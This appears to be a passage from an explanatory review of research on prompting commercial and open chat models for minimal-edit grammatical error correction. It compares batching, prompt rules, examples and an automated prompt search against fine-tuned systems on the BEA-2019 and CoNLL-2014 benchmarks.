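The vote also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across ten prompts, Gemma 2's single answers averaged 43.9 on BEA-dev, with a standard deviation of 2.6. With the vote, the average was 50.7 and the standard deviation 1.2. Someone without labelled data for choosing a prompt may find the smaller spread as useful as the higher score, although they would still have to choose a threshold.

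Correcting every sentence eight times takes more computing. On BEA-dev, scores levelled off at about four versions, so four might be enough for learner writing. The method also helps much less when the model already edits cautiously. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned with edit-wise preference optimisation gained only 1.3 points on BEA-test and lost 0.2 on CWEB-G.

### A rule, eight examples and a list of errors

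Karpo and Chernodub went back to the prompt and built it up in stages. They started with a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, then added a rule to make the smallest possible edits and not to paraphrase, improve fluency or change the style. Next came eight worked examples and a list of ERRANT's 25 error types, each with a short explanation and a sample correction. Finally, they put several sentences in each request. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BEA-dev:

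| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| Minimal-edit rule | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Rule and eight examples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 |
| Rule, examples and error list | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, with 15 sentences per request | 69.8 | 39.6 | 60.5 |

Between the first and last rows, unmatched edits per 100 reference edits fell from about 38 to 17, and matched edits fell from 51 to 40. The prompts made Opus more selective, but it also made about a fifth fewer correct edits.

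The minimal-edit rule helped the other six models more, raising their F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points. It cut recall by 6 to 22 points across all seven models. The examples then restored some of the lost recall for six of the seven and added 1.3 to 3.0 points of F0.5 for most of them.

The eight examples came from the BEA-2019 training set, and they show the annotators' habits better than a rule can. In one, the annotators left the clumsy opening *Like what was once* unchanged, which shows the model how much awkwardness they let pass. Another has a faulty correction that ends *than say saying something stupid*. The examples can help without being perfect English, presumably because they mainly show how much to change.

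The list of error types was less useful. It improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but lowered those of the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4, and it didn't help the small Qwen3. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the strongest models use the list as a limit on what they may change, while for the others it is noise.

The list limits changes only loosely, though, because it includes wrong nouns, wrong verbs and a category for other complex errors. A model can still replace *chances* with *opportunities* and label the change as a correction of noun choice. Preventing such changes therefore depends mostly on the instruction to leave acceptable words alone.

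### Many sentences in one request

Karpo and Chernodub originally put several sentences in each request to save time and money. The long prompt has about 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so sharing it among 15 sentences adds about 75 tokens to each. They then found that grouping sentences also made most of the models edit less. The table shows precision and recall on BEA-dev with 1, 15 and 120 sentences per request, using the prompt with examples and the error list.

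| Model | P, 1 | P, 15 | P, 120 | R, 1 | R, 15 | R, 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 41.3 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 59.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.1 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 36.5 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
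| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 55.1 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 32.8 | 24.8 | 11.4 |

For the three leading models, 15 sentences per request gave roughly the best balance, but the gain in F0.5 was only 0.8 to 2.1 points. With larger batches, some models corrected too little. At 120 sentences per request, Qwen3 left 81% unchanged, although only about 36% of the sentences in BEA-dev need no correction. An automatic fluency score also fell as the batches grew, which suggests that the models left more awkward phrasing in place.

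Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other words in its input as it processes each word. These weights must add up to one, so a longer input spreads them more thinly. They suggest that a model given one sentence has enough attention left for stylistic changes, while a model given many sentences responds only to the most obvious errors. They did not look inside any model to test this.

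Two of the seven models don't fit the explanation well. As the batch size increased, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had higher recall and made heavy rewrites more often. Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Another possibility is that a long list of separate sentences looks more like a proofreading job than a request to improve someone's writing, but nobody has tested that either.

Users who need only one sentence corrected can't benefit directly. The researchers suggest adding other faulty sentences to the request and discarding the corrections to those extra sentences, but they haven't tried this yet.

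### A hundred prompts per model

The last step was a search guided by BEA-dev scores. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the changes, with occasional guidance from a researcher. In each round it did the following:

1. It used ERRANT to find a type of error that the current prompt handled badly, then examined individual sentences.
2. It proposed a single change, such as a rule against a particular edit or a new example.
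3. It kept the change only if the overall F0.5 rose and the score for the targeted error type moved as predicted.

To save money, Karpo and Chernodub searched for prompts using only Qwen3 and three cheaper commercial models, trying about a hundred prompts on each. They then gave each leading model the prompt tuned for a cheaper related model, so Gemini 3.1-Pro used the one developed on Gemini 3 Flash.

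The searches produced quite different prompts. The GPT prompt dropped the error list and gained rules about tense and about commas that join two complete sentences. The Claude prompt kept the list and gained two detailed sets of comma rules. The Gemini prompt replaced the list with a plain description of what to fix and what to leave alone. It included the sentence "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake" and banned synonyms and most punctuation changes.

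Many of the new rules concern the annotators' preferences as much as English grammar. All four prompts deal with commas, and three ask for a comma after an opening such as *In my opinion*, where many good writers leave it out. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that the models had already learned enough grammar but not the annotators' conventions.

For Gemini 3.1-Pro, the effect on BEA-test was large. The two approximate recall figures below follow from the precision and F0.5.

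| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, plain instruction | 53.3 | about 74 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, hand-written prompt, 15 sentences | 74.1 | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, prompt after the search, 15 sentences | 82.3 | about 66 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 82.3 | 67.0 | 78.7 |

Gemini's precision rose by almost 30 points, while its recall fell by only about eight. It could therefore drop most of its unmatched edits without losing many corrections, once the prompt made clear which edits to drop.

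On CoNLL-2014, the search's effect ranged from a gain of 4.8 points for Qwen3 to a loss of 0.7 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The hand-written prompt in this table is the one with examples and the error list, and each model used the batch size that had worked best for it on BEA-dev.

| Model | CoNLL-2014, plain | CoNLL-2014, hand-written | CoNLL-2014, after search | BEA-test, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
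| GPT-5.4 | 48.17 | 63.99 | 65.53 | 73.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.77 | 66.04 | 65.80 | 75.14 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 48.30 | 62.59 | 67.08 | 72.87 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.03 | 65.83 | 65.15 | 73.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.30 | 64.75 | 64.35 | 73.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.70 | 60.91 | 64.91 | 68.71 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53.12 | 54.95 | 59.76 | 67.65 |

With the hand-written prompt, five of the seven models matched or beat GECToR-2024's 73.1 on BEA-test, or fell short by no more than 0.3 points. The cheap GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on both tests, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make better minimal edits. The search then raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 74.59 on BEA-test and Qwen3 to 68.84. Qwen3 had scored about 56 with a plain instruction, so a better prompt and small batches raised its score as much as Goto and colleagues' eight-way vote did. Neither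 study combined the two methods.

A prompt that suits one model can sharply lower another's scores. With the prompt tuned for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 made only 7% of the reference's corrections on BEA-dev, and its F0.5 fell to 23.6. The commercial models' scores fell less with one another's prompts, but each model did best with its own.

### How close to parity

Karpo and Chernodub describe their result as parity with the best fine-tuned systems, which is reasonable for Gemini 3.1-Pro's score on BEA-test. They ran each configuration only once, so we can't tell from a difference of 0.38 points which system is better. On BEA-dev, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.5 with a batch size of 15, 59.3 with 30 and 60.1 with 60. If some of that variation is due to chance, a repeat of the BEA-test run could easily put Gemini ahead of the fine-tuned Gemma 2 or a point behind it.

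The claim is much less true of CoNLL-2014, where Gemini's 67.08 is 3.2 points below the fine-tuned record of 70.26. Gemini's score is also almost the same as the 67.05 that Türker and Eryiğit got from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple minimal-edit instruction. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted with examples, the error list and batches of 60 sentences, scored only 64.75. On BEA-test, however, the elaborate prompt scored higher than the simple instruction, 73.51 to 64.91.

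The most likely reason is that the elaborate prompts were fitted to BEA-2019. The examples in the prompts came from the BEA-2019 training set, and the search used scores on the development set, which has the same sources and annotation style as BEA-test. The search lowered the CoNLL-2014 scores of three models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. On CoNLL-2014, Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 44.4 with the hand-written prompt, compared with 59.8 for Sonnet 4.5 with the simple instruction. Sonnet 4.6's precision was only four points higher.

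The fine-tuned Gemma 2 had the same advantage, since its developers trained it partly on BEA-2019 data and chose their settings on BEA-dev, so the comparison on BEA-test is fair. It doesn't show that an unadapted chat model matches a specialised one, because Gemini, though not retrained, needed a prompt shaped by thousands of professionally corrected sentences from the same source as the test. A school whose teachers correct in a different style would have to build its own set of corrections to get a similar benefit.

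Commercial models may also have seen the public parts of these benchmarks during training, including all of CoNLL-2014 and the BEA-2019 training and development sets. The BEA-test references are secret, so the models are less likely to have memorised them. Gemini did relatively badly on CoNLL-2014, where memorised answers should have helped it most, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores. Familiarity with the annotators' style could still have helped Gemini on BEA-test.

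Chat models compare less well on BEA-dev. Claude Opus 4.6's 60.5 is the highest score that Karpo and Chernodub report there for any prompt and batch size, while a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 67.2. Some of that gap comes from Staruch and colleagues' repairs to the references. BEA-test also has more references, so a chat model's wording is more likely to match one.

Karpo and Chernodub did not test the prompts on JFLEG or ask people to judge the corrections, so the scores measure only agreement with minimal-edit references. Karpo and Chernodub note that the prompts may make the models worse at rewriting for fluency. A prompt that forbids synonyms and restructuring would probably leave *the possibility to know people* unchanged, which suits a language teacher better than someone finishing a cover letter.

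The parity is also only with single specialised models. The 2022 combination of six older systems still scores higher on BEA-test, at 79.90, and the 2024 ensemble scores 81.4. Those systems stay the same as long as their owners keep the files. But Google offers no fixed version of Gemini 3.1-Pro, so it could change the model without notice, and the same prompt might then produce a different score.
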